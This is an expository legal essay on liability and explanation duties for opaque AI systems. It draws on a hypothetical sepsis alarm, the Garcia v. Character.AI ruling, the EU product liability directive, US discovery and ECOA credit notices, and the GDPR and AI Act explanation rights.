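The judge in *Garcia* held that Character.AI was a product so far as the mother's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". The mother complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, but also that the app didn't confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and didn't let users exclude indecent content. The harmful conversations didn't defeat her claims, because she alleged that the app's design had made them possible.

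The judge also let the failure-to-warn claim proceed. The mother said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers, and the judge did not require her to show that she had heeded warnings in the past.

*Garcia* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, and refused in July 2025 to send the question to an appeals court early, as the National Law Review notes. The case later settled without a trial. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give claimants false hope.

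The ruling also puts little pressure on companies to explain their models. A company could check ages, add a reporting button, remove the human mannerisms and filter indecent content without learning why its model wrote any particular sentence.

### After *Garcia*

Lawyers have taken up the ruling faster than courts have. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe a shift from treating AI platforms as services to treating them as products. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reads *Garcia* as extending the reasoning of the social media cases to AI systems that stand alone. But several court decisions in 2026 concerned procedure:

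- In February, a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service, and the court had not decided whether it was a product by late May, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).
- In April, a federal judge let *Lyons v. OpenAI*, which includes a strict liability claim, continue. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that he decided only whether the case should wait for a similar one in state court.

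Companies still dispute that AI systems can be defective products. In May, Google asked a court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suited to product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) counted over 20 pending suits against OpenAI in June, when Florida had just become the first state to sue the company.

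Section 230 gives claimants another reason to focus on design. This US statute protects online services from liability as publishers of what other people post. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the defence remains strong against claims that treat a service as a publisher, but claims about system design or safety features have sometimes gone ahead. After a social media trial that Meta lost, the court likewise distinguished harm caused by design features from harm caused by content. Meta expects an appeals court to overturn the result, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. If that happens, the reasoning in *Garcia* will look less secure.

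A claimant also has to identify a specific defect. In *Bogard v. TikTok*, decided three months before *Garcia*, a federal judge in California dismissed parents' claims against TikTok and YouTube. The law firm Dechert explains that the parents had not clearly identified a product or a design defect, and that the judge did not think product liability applied to the platforms' content moderation process. A complaint that an alarm is "a black box" could fail because it is similarly vague. The family would do better to argue that the alarm should have sent borderline patients to a nurse.

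### What the EU directive covers

A new European Union directive treats software as a product. It covers AI systems whether they run on a hospital's own computers or in the cloud, but it doesn't cover information as such. That exclusion could lead to disputes like the one in *Garcia* about whether a chatbot's harmful answer is a fault in the software or content. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones.

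Liability falls mainly on the manufacturer, which includes the developer of an AI system. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable too. A hospital that only uses an alarm is not liable under these rules. It becomes a manufacturer if it builds an alarm for its own use, and it can become one if it substantially modifies someone else's. Noncommercial open-source software is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

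The directive also covers software that changes after sale. Manufacturers can ordinarily escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within their control, or from a lack of updates needed for safety. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. An AI developer therefore can't escape liability for a missed patient by showing that the alarm learned the error after sale.

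Compensation is available for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not create liability on their own.

The directive excludes many of the decisions people most want explained. If a bank's opaque model wrongly rejects a woman for a mortgage and she pays another lender €4,000 more in interest, she has no claim under the directive, however defective the model is. A man whom hiring software rejects because of his age has no claim under it either, if all he loses is the job and its salary. Both may have claims under other laws, but the directive gives the makers of lending and hiring software almost no reason to make those decisions explainable.

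### Is a missed diagnosis a lack of safety?

Even a patient with a physical injury faces the objection, raised by Wei and colleagues, that the EU test concerns safety, and an algorithm that overlooks a lesion may perform badly without being unsafe. The directive gives this argument some support because it requires courts to judge a product by its safety, not its fitness for use. A hairdryer that blows cold air, for example, is useless but still safe.

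The distinction works poorly for a product whose job is to prevent harm. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire is both useless and dangerous. Under the directive, which uses this example, courts must consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to fulfil that purpose. The sepsis alarm fits the description almost exactly. Software that looks for tumours on scans probably fits too, though its developer could argue that it only informs the radiologist. The objection is much stronger against a program that summarises medical records.

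An alarm's failure to serve its purpose is only one circumstance the court weighs, and a single missed case is weak evidence of a defect. The family's case would be far stronger if the developer had promised that the alarm would catch 90 percent of cases and it caught only 70 percent at this hospital. The family could prove that shortfall from the hospital's results without looking inside the model.

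Opacity could matter more directly if doctors needed explanations to use the alarm safely. Courts must consider a product's design, its instructions, its users' needs and any relevant safety rules. If those rules required the alarm to let doctors oversee it effectively, an alarm that gave them nothing to check might not be as safe as the law requires.

The small number of past product liability cases is a reason for some caution about how much the new directive will achieve. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 litigated cases in 25 member states from 2000 to 2016, or about 32 a year. One traditional explanation is that litigation is expensive, so patients sue the doctor or hospital rather than the manufacturer.

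### Defects nobody could have discovered

A developer might admit that its AI system was defective but argue that nobody could have known. The European Union allows this defence if the manufacturer proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance.

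The defence also does not succeed merely because nobody could explain the model. Suppose the alarm regularly misses patients whose heart medication slows their pulse. The developer may not know what inside the model causes this, but it could have discovered the pattern by comparing results for patients on and off the medication. The defence is stronger when the failure depends on a rare combination of circumstances that no reasonable set of tests would include.

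The defence can also weaken over time, because the relevant knowledge may include what becomes available while the developer still controls the product, which it generally does as long as it can send updates. Reports of patients the alarm missed may make a defect discoverable in the alarm's second year even if nobody could have found it in the first.

Better explanation methods would narrow the defence further. If a reliable method could reveal that an alarm ignores a group of patients, a developer that never tried it would struggle to call the defect undiscoverable. For now, a developer can point to the disagreements among methods that O'Shaughnessy describes and argue that no available method would have given a trustworthy answer.

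Member states may remove the defence for specific categories of products if the public interest justifies it. The developer of an opaque medical alarm could therefore escape liability in one EU country and have to pay for the same undiscoverable defect in another.

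## Who has to prove what when the model cannot be read?

Opacity normally helps the defendant. The claimant carries the burden of proof, so if a court can't tell from the evidence why an alarm didn't sound, the claimant loses. The developer also holds most of the evidence, including test results and complaints from other hospitals, and has little reason to volunteer it.

Suppose the patient who lost a leg after the sepsis alarm failed lives in an EU country, and that the alarm reached the market in spring 2027 and failed later that year. The family has the medical chart, which shows a racing pulse and low blood pressure at midnight. They don't know what score the alarm computed, whether it received the blood pressure reading, or how often it misses patients like this one.

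The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* leaves the burden of proof on claimants, who must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But Articles 9 and 10 help claimants obtain evidence and sometimes let the court presume what they cannot prove. The directive's introductory paragraphs, called recitals, help courts interpret the binding articles. They justify this help on the grounds that manufacturers know far more than claimants about how their products work.

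### Getting the developer's records

The family has to sue first, because the directive gives no right to see evidence before a case begins, though national law may. In most European countries the losing side pays much of the winner's legal costs, so the family takes a financial risk before it knows what the records contain.

In court, the family must present enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible. The chart and a specialist's opinion that the midnight readings pointed to sepsis might be enough. But the directive doesn't define plausibility, as the law firm Jones Day notes in its commentary *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, so courts may apply different standards. If the family shows that its claim is plausible, the developer must hand over the relevant evidence at its disposal.

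Under recital 42 of the European Union's product liability directive, the evidence a developer must disclose can include documents it has to create by compiling or classifying what it already has. A developer with thousands of raw test results might have to produce a table of missed patients by age, sex and medication. The court can also order the developer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. This is a large change for countries where litigants have traditionally seen little of each other's files. The law firm Reed Smith's survey of the member states, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), reports that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond existing Belgian law.

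The developer gets some protection. Courts may order only necessary and proportionate disclosure, and they can keep trade secrets confidential by restricting who reads a document or allowing a redacted copy. The developer can also request evidence from the family, such as the patient's earlier medical records.

None of this creates a right to an explanation. Compiling available evidence may not include running new experiments on the model, so a developer that never found out why its alarm misses certain patients may have nothing to disclose on that point. The log from that night may also be on the hospital's server. A hospital that only used the alarm is not a defendant under the directive, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

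Article 9 therefore gives developers a reason to keep their records orderly enough to produce in court. It also gives developers who are worried about liability a reason to test less, because a court cannot order them to disclose test results that don't exist.

### When the court presumes a defect

If the developer fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires, the court presumes that the alarm was defective. The recitals describe this presumption as an incentive to comply. The incentive should work well when the developer's records are only slightly damaging. But if the developer's own tests prove the defect, it loses less by withholding them, since disclosure would lead to the same finding and might help other families sue. Member states can add their own penalties.

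The court also presumes a defect if the family shows that the alarm violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against this kind of harm. Recital 46 applies this presumption to products that lack the legally required means to log their operation. This is the directive's clearest incentive to keep logs, because a developer that leaves out a required log no longer benefits from the missing evidence. Leaving out a log that no law requires doesn't trigger the presumption.

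Regulation therefore determines how much this rule can do. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. Those duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. Once they do, the family could argue that an alarm that gave doctors only a score broke a mandatory requirement, and ask the court to presume the alarm defective. The threat of damages would then encourage explainability fairly directly, but only up to the level the regulation requires.

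An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use also leads to a presumption of defect. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes. A hospital alarm that froze and stayed frozen would probably qualify. If the alarm ran normally but gave a very sick patient a low risk score, the family would find it much harder to argue that the malfunction was obvious, since every such tool misses some patients. Making the software reliable protects a developer from this presumption, but making it explainable adds no further protection.

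The family must also show that the defect caused the loss of the leg. The court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, which it judges mainly from similar cases. Reports from other hospitals where the alarm failed in the same way could help the family considerably. A developer that receives such reports has good reason to fix the fault quickly. The directive doesn't settle whether a defect that the court has only presumed is enough for it to presume causation too. If it isn't, the family could still have to prove causation when a developer withholds its records.

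### When proof is too difficult

Article 10(4) deals most directly with opaque models. It applies when the developer has disclosed its evidence but the family still faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. If the family shows that the unproven element is likely, the court must presume it.

The recitals name machine learning as an example of complex technology and mention causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The family has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but doesn't have to prove that difficulty or explain how the alarm's features create it. Requiring that explanation would deny help to claimants who can't understand the model.

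A claimant must still show that a defect is likely. Suppose the developer's disclosed tests show that the alarm misses one in ten patients overall but one in four of those taking heart medication that slows the pulse, and this patient was taking such medication. The family could then argue that a defect is likely without knowing what in the model causes the pattern. If the tests show nothing unusual, the difficulty of reading the model won't be enough for the claim to succeed.

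Suppose doctors agree that 60 of every 100 such patients would have kept the leg with prompt treatment. Recital 48 acknowledges that national courts often require a high degree of probability to prove causation, and a court applying that standard might reject the claim. If the court instead accepts that firmer proof is excessively difficult and treats 60 percent as likely, it presumes causation and the developer has to disprove it. If the figure were 40 percent, the family would probably lose under either approach.

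The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, and can also dispute that proof is excessively difficult. It might produce a log showing that the alarm sounded and someone silenced it, or medical evidence that this patient would have lost the leg anyway. To disprove a defect, it would mostly rely on tests, such as one showing that the apparent problem with heart medication disappears in a larger sample.

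Explanation could help the developer too. A developer that can show faithfully how the alarm reached its score can argue that the family faces no excessive difficulty and should prove its case in the ordinary way. An explanation would be most useful to an innocent developer, which might use it to show that the hospital's monitor had stopped sending blood pressure readings. If the alarm is opaque and there is no log, that developer might lack the evidence to rebut a presumption against it. But a developer that suspects its alarm is at fault has less reason to want an explanation, so Article 10(4) rewards good testing more dependably than explainability.

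Who has to prove what depends largely on how easily courts find that proof is too difficult. Reed Smith reports that proposals in Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than the directive, which does not expressly let member states vary the threshold. According to Jones Day, Sweden reads the presumptions as a "de facto" reversal of the burden of proof, although the directive's recitals say it avoids one. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* notes that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on Article 10.

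### Rules that no court has applied

The directive covers products that companies first place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old directive covers only products from before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product released that day. The EU corrected the date in May 2026. An older alarm can still come under the new rules if its developer substantially modifies it later, including through a software update or the system's own continuous learning.

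Member states had until 9 December to change their national laws, and many were late. In August 2026 Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken only initial steps and five with no known public progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), an article for a German technology site, reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October and that it takes effect on 9 December. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not submitted a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

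If a member state is late in transposing the directive, injured patients generally can't enforce it directly against a private company, because directives bind member states. An Austrian court would then have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as it could, but it could not create a presumption that contradicts Austrian law.

No court has applied the new rules because, in early December 2026, they do not yet cover any product. Judgments may also be slow to come, since the study that Wei and colleagues cite found only 547 litigated cases from 2000 to 2016. Easier proof might lead to more cases. The directive requires member states to publish final judgments from their appeal courts, so later claimants should be able to find them. The Commission's first evaluation is due by December 2030.

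### The AI Liability Directive

The product liability directive does little for a family whose complaint is about the hospital. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have covered deployers as well as developers, and could have helped people claim for harms such as discrimination where national law already allowed compensation.

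Its disclosure duty applied to high-risk AI systems. A court could order a developer or deployer to disclose evidence about a system plausibly suspected of causing harm. People who hadn't yet sued could also apply for an order if the company had refused their request for the evidence. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

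The proposal also contained a presumption of causation, which addressed a narrow but difficult problem. Suppose the hospital ignored an instruction to check the alarm's performance every month. The family can prove that failure, but may be unable to prove that monthly checks would have changed what the alarm did that night. Under the proposal, the court would have presumed this link if three conditions held:

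- The hospital had breached a duty directly intended to protect against the harm.
- The breach had reasonably likely influenced the alarm's output, or its failure to produce one.
- The family had proved that the alarm's failure caused the injury.

For high-risk systems, the defendant could avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. The Commission expected this exception to encourage transparency and record-keeping. It would have rewarded explainability more directly than anything in the product liability directive does, because a company that made its system easy to examine would have kept the ordinary burden of proof on the claimant.

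The directive might still not have helped the sepsis family. Its recitals excluded harm caused by a human decision when the AI had only supplied information or advice, on the reasoning that such harm was no harder to trace than any other human mistake. The hospital would have argued that its alarm merely advised the staff. Human review could therefore have taken a case outside the directive, even if the reviewer had no realistic way of spotting the error.

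The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. There have been calls to revive the directive, but fault claims over AI still depend on each country's rules of proof.

### What the family could do in the United States

An American family also carries the burden of proof, but it can usually obtain far more of the evidence. In federal court, once its complaint states a plausible claim, the family can request any relevant material that isn't privileged, as long as the request is proportionate to the case. Most malpractice suits go to state courts, whose rules are often modelled on the federal ones.

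The family's lawyer could request the alarm's log, internal test results and complaints from other hospitals, and could question the engineers under oath about how they tested the alarm and what managers did with the results. The EU directive doesn't provide for such questioning. The lawyer could also demand documents from the hospital even if the family sued only the developer. These requests generally cover only existing documents, so the EU's rule on compiling new ones is broader in that respect.

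This access rewards companies that can prove they tested carefully. It is also expensive, and a company that expects lawyers to read its emails may avoid writing down its doubts.

US courts can sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who didn't have to prove what the workers had done wrong. For the doctrine to apply, the accident must ordinarily be of a kind that happens through negligence, and the evidence must indicate that the defendant was responsible.

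In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the California Supreme Court stretched the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't know which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The court applied the inference of negligence to all of them, which put pressure on them to explain what had happened. A patient whose sepsis is missed by an opaque alarm is in a similar position, because the hospital and the developer can each blame the other. But appendix surgery doesn't normally injure a healthy shoulder, whereas even a carefully built alarm misses some cases of sepsis. Product liability law has a similar inference for malfunctions, which Ramakrishnan's "behavioral malfunction" doctrine would extend to AI, but under either one a missed case doesn't by itself show that the alarm was defective.

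The federal rules allow limited penalties when a party destroys a log. The duty to preserve electronic records begins when a party should anticipate a lawsuit. If the party then fails to take reasonable care and loses records that cannot be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side's case. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A hospital that overwrites its logs every 30 days will often avoid penalties, because the family may not suspect the alarm until months later.

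### Getting an explanation admitted as evidence

The family will almost certainly need an expert to build an argument from the records. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which the federal judiciary tightened in December 2023, the side calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. If the expert runs a post-hoc explanation method on the alarm and concludes that the alarm gave too little weight to low blood pressure, the developer will ask how often the method is right about this model. Since such methods can disagree with one another, the judge may exclude the explanation before the jury hears it.

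A simpler experiment is more likely to succeed. The expert could feed the patient's record back into the alarm, change only the medication entry and see whether the score rises. That requires a copy of the model as it was that night, along with its inputs. A developer that updates its alarm every month and keeps no old versions makes the experiment impossible. The scorecard doesn't require a preserved model, because the expert can add up the points in court.

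The rules are less settled when a party offers a machine's output without an expert. In August 2025 a committee of the federal judiciary published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to such output, except for the readings of simple scientific instruments. Under the proposal, if the hospital offered the alarm's low score as proof that the patient had not looked seriously ill, it would have to show that the alarm was reliable. The proposal is not in force in 2026, so judges still rely on existing rules, including one that lets a party authenticate a system's output by showing that the system produces accurate results.

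The table compares what the family could do about different gaps in the evidence. It assumes the new directive covers the alarm and uses the federal rules for the United States.

| Gap in the evidence | European Union, claim against the developer | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The developer refuses to hand over its tests | The court presumes a defect | The court orders disclosure and can treat disputed facts as proved if the developer still refuses |
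| The alarm lacks a log that safety law requires | The court presumes a defect | The family can use the violation as evidence of negligence |
| The hospital overwrote the log before anyone expected a suit | National law decides | Usually no penalty |
| The records are complete, but nobody can explain the score | The court presumes a defect or causation if the family shows that proof is too difficult and the missing element is likely | The family must show that its case is more likely than not |

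In the last row, the two systems may be closer than they look. If European courts take "likely" to mean more probable than not, the presumption mainly lowers the family's standard of proof to the one Americans already face. But the European developer then has to disprove the presumed fact, while the American developer can still win by leaving the jury undecided.

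## When does the law require reasons for an automated decision?

Tort law rarely entitles anyone to an explanation. The sepsis family could win damages for carelessness or a defect without learning why the alarm didn't sound. Some statutes and constitutional rules do impose a reasons-giving duty, which is a duty to tell a person why a decision about them was made. The person doesn't have to show that the decision was careless, or even wrong.

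Legal duties to give reasons for automated decisions mostly concern money, jobs and public benefits, where negligence and product liability offer little recourse. Whether these duties push companies towards explainable AI depends on what counts as a reason and what happens to a company that gives none.

### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a US law against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to send an adverse-action notice when they refuse credit, close an account or worsen its terms. The notice must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Congress added this duty in 1976, expecting that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less and that applicants could correct mistakes.

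Suppose a woman applies for a loan to buy a used car. The lender's scorecard gives her 65 points, and she needs 115. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender can't just tell her that she missed the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. An adequate notice might read:

> We cannot approve your application for a $12,000 car loan. Our principal reasons are late payments on your credit card in the past year, the age of the automobile, and the short time you have been in your job.

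The lender needn't explain why an old car makes her a worse risk, but the car's age must really have counted against her. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed:

| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
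| Payment history | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Age of automobile | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Time in job | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Income | 30 | 28 | None |

The largest shortfalls supply the reasons. Her income isn't one of them, though she might have guessed that it was.

An opaque model doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender needs a post-hoc explanation to estimate how much each one mattered. The estimate can be ambiguous. For example, if late payments count heavily only against people who are new in their jobs, there is no obvious way to divide the effect between late payments and time in the job.

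The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. The CFPB added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". The circular came closer to requiring interpretable models than negligence or product liability does, though a lender that could prove its explanations accurate could still use an opaque model.

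A second circular, in September 2023, addressed lenders that choose the closest reason on the bureau's sample form. If an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an adequate reason. If it cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender may have to identify the kind of business.

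The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, according to the National Consumer Law Center. The law firm Krieg DeVault says the bureau's position is that it should reissue even lawful guidance only if doing so reduces compliance burdens. But the withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, and most of what both circulars told lenders comes from the regulation and its official commentary. Under the commentary, reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. The footnote on validating post-hoc explanations has no such explicit basis, so a lender can now argue more easily that a reasonable approximation is accurate enough.

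The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires another notice when a lender relies on a credit report. The notice identifies the agency that supplied the report and tells the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries. These factors explain the score but may not explain the refusal. An applicant's score might be low because her credit cards are near their limits, while the lender turned her down mainly because the car was old. ECOA would still require the lender to tell her about the car.

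### What EU companies have to explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers far more than credit. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make such a decision if a contract requires it, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

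Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people affected by automated decisions request "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars argued for years about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision, because the GDPR mentions such an explanation only in a recital.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check. When she asked the credit assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet, for an explanation, it sent information implying that her credit standing was very good.

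The court held that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her personal data it used and how. It can't just send her a formula or a detailed account of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from this duty.

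The court suggested that it may be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the explanation might be that she scored 470, that the operator required 500, and that she would have scored 530 if she had lived at her address for two years instead of five months. A company can find this out by rerunning an opaque model with altered data, as the sepsis family's expert might. The GDPR therefore doesn't require an interpretable model, but the explanation has to be true of the system the company used.

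ECOA and the CJEU's ruling address different questions among those Doshi-Velez and colleagues listed in 2017. ECOA requires a company to give the main factors in a decision, while the court accepted an explanation of whether a change would have altered the outcome. Neither expressly requires a company to explain why it treated two similar applicants differently, which may be what an applicant who suspects discrimination most wants to know.

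Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU rejected this general exclusion. A company that wants to withhold information to protect a trade secret or other people's data must show it to the data protection authority or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. A judge can therefore compare an explanation with the underlying method even if CK cannot, so giving a misleading explanation is riskier.

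The case also shows how slowly the right can work, and few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for as long as CK did. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still working out what the company had to tell her.

### If an employee approves the decision

A company might try to avoid Article 22, and the explanation that comes with it, by having an employee approve each decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt how much the right can achieve, partly because the word "solely" excludes so many decisions. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance that token human involvement doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

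The CJEU narrowed the loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

If the court had accepted this, SCHUFA would have owed the woman no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender generally couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that such reliance was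 enough even if bank employees took part in the decisions.

The CJEU didn't set a percentage of refusals above which a bank counts as drawing strongly on a score. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants probably does, while one that refuses 60 after its staff have studied each applicant's finances probably doesn't. An applicant who sees only her own refusal can't tell how strongly the bank draws on the score, so she may need the bank's figures to prove her right to an explanation.

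The ruling's scope is also less certain when the same company calculates the score and makes the final decision. The court was worried partly about information being split between two companies, which doesn't happen when a bank scores its own customers. But a decisive score affects the customer just as much when the bank calculates it, so the court's reasoning could well extend to that case.

After SCHUFA, a lender that wants to stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR has a reason to give its reviewers real influence. It could also have them overturn a few refusals just to make their influence look real. If the influence is real, the applicant gets a person's judgement but may lose the right to an explanation of the score behind the decision.

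Newer EU laws avoid the word "solely". From 20 November 2026, consumers can request an explanation under the revised Consumer Credit Directive whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) treats the GDPR as an important guide to what that explanation must contain, since the two laws use similar wording, but notes that not everyone agrees.

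### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. Article 86, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

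The right covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, apart from those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, rank job applicants or determine who gets public benefits. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. CK would therefore still rely on the GDPR, but a job applicant might need Article 86 if a recruiter had considered an AI ranking and then made a real choice. Article 86 usually wouldn't help the sepsis patient, because the alarm would normally count as high-risk as a medical device, a category the Act covers separately from Annex III.

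Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act that July postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026), but it did not postpone Article 86.

In practice, the right may cover few systems before December 2027, because the EU postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, among others. Some systems may stay outside it for much longer. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that reach the market before the new date, unless the design later changes significantly. According to the amending regulation's recitals on EUR-Lex, the exemption extends to later copies of the same model. Read literally, these provisions could leave someone rejected in 2030 by unchanged hiring software from 2026 with no right to an explanation. The opposing argument is that the exemption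 is meant to spare companies from redesigning or recertifying their products, and explaining a decision requires neither. The CJEU has not yet settled the question. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for guidelines encouraging deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request. It also recommends that deployers who refuse to explain a decision give their reasons within a short deadline.

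### Decisions by public bodies

The US Constitution limits how public bodies use opaque software. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a fair chance to object. "Property" can include a public job that the employer may end only for good cause, or a benefit the person is legally entitled to. Private lenders and employers generally have no such constitutional duty.

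In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the court applied this rule to an algorithm. The school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved students' test results, and a teacher could lose her job over a low score. SAS kept the formulas and code secret. Teachers received general information about the method, but neither they nor their expert could recalculate the scores. The district didn't check the scores, and correcting one teacher's score could have changed everyone else's.

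The federal judge thought that something as ordinary as a typing mistake or a bug could make a score wrong, and that teachers had no meaningful way to find out. He let their due process claim go to trial but rejected their other constitutional claims, including the argument that the scores were too inaccurate for the district to use rationally. So the district could rely on a crude measure, but it might have to let teachers check the calculation.

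The judge handled trade secrets differently from the CJEU. He said that if a public body bases such serious decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The district might therefore have to stop using SAS's software, which gives public bodies a reason to buy software whose results someone outside the developer can verify. The district settled later that year, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

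The law professor Ashley Deeks wants courts to demand explanations for automated decisions more often. In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she argues that judges in criminal, administrative and civil cases will increasingly face machine-learning systems, and that by asking for explanations they will shape how explainable AI develops. A judge sees a particular decision and knows what the affected person needs to challenge it. An explanation that helps a defendant at sentencing may be useless to a court reviewing an agency's rule, so Deeks expects courts to develop suitable standards gradually, as they did with much of tort law.

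This approach depends on courts issuing judgments, but the Houston case settled before trial. The ruling in that case doesn't bind other courts, and a company or agency that expects to lose can often settle before a judge sets a standard. Deeks was writing about American courts, but the CJEU has come closer to what she describes by turning the vague phrase "meaningful information" into requirements that national courts across the EU must apply.

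### What happens if a company gives no reasons

A company's incentive to explain its decisions also depends on who can enforce the duty and what the company would have to pay.

| Duty | Who can enforce it | What the affected person can recover |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA notice | The applicant or public authorities | Actual losses, up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and legal fees |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act notice | Public authorities; most courts do not let applicants sue | Usually nothing |
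| GDPR explanation | The affected person or a data protection authority | Proven financial or non-financial harm |
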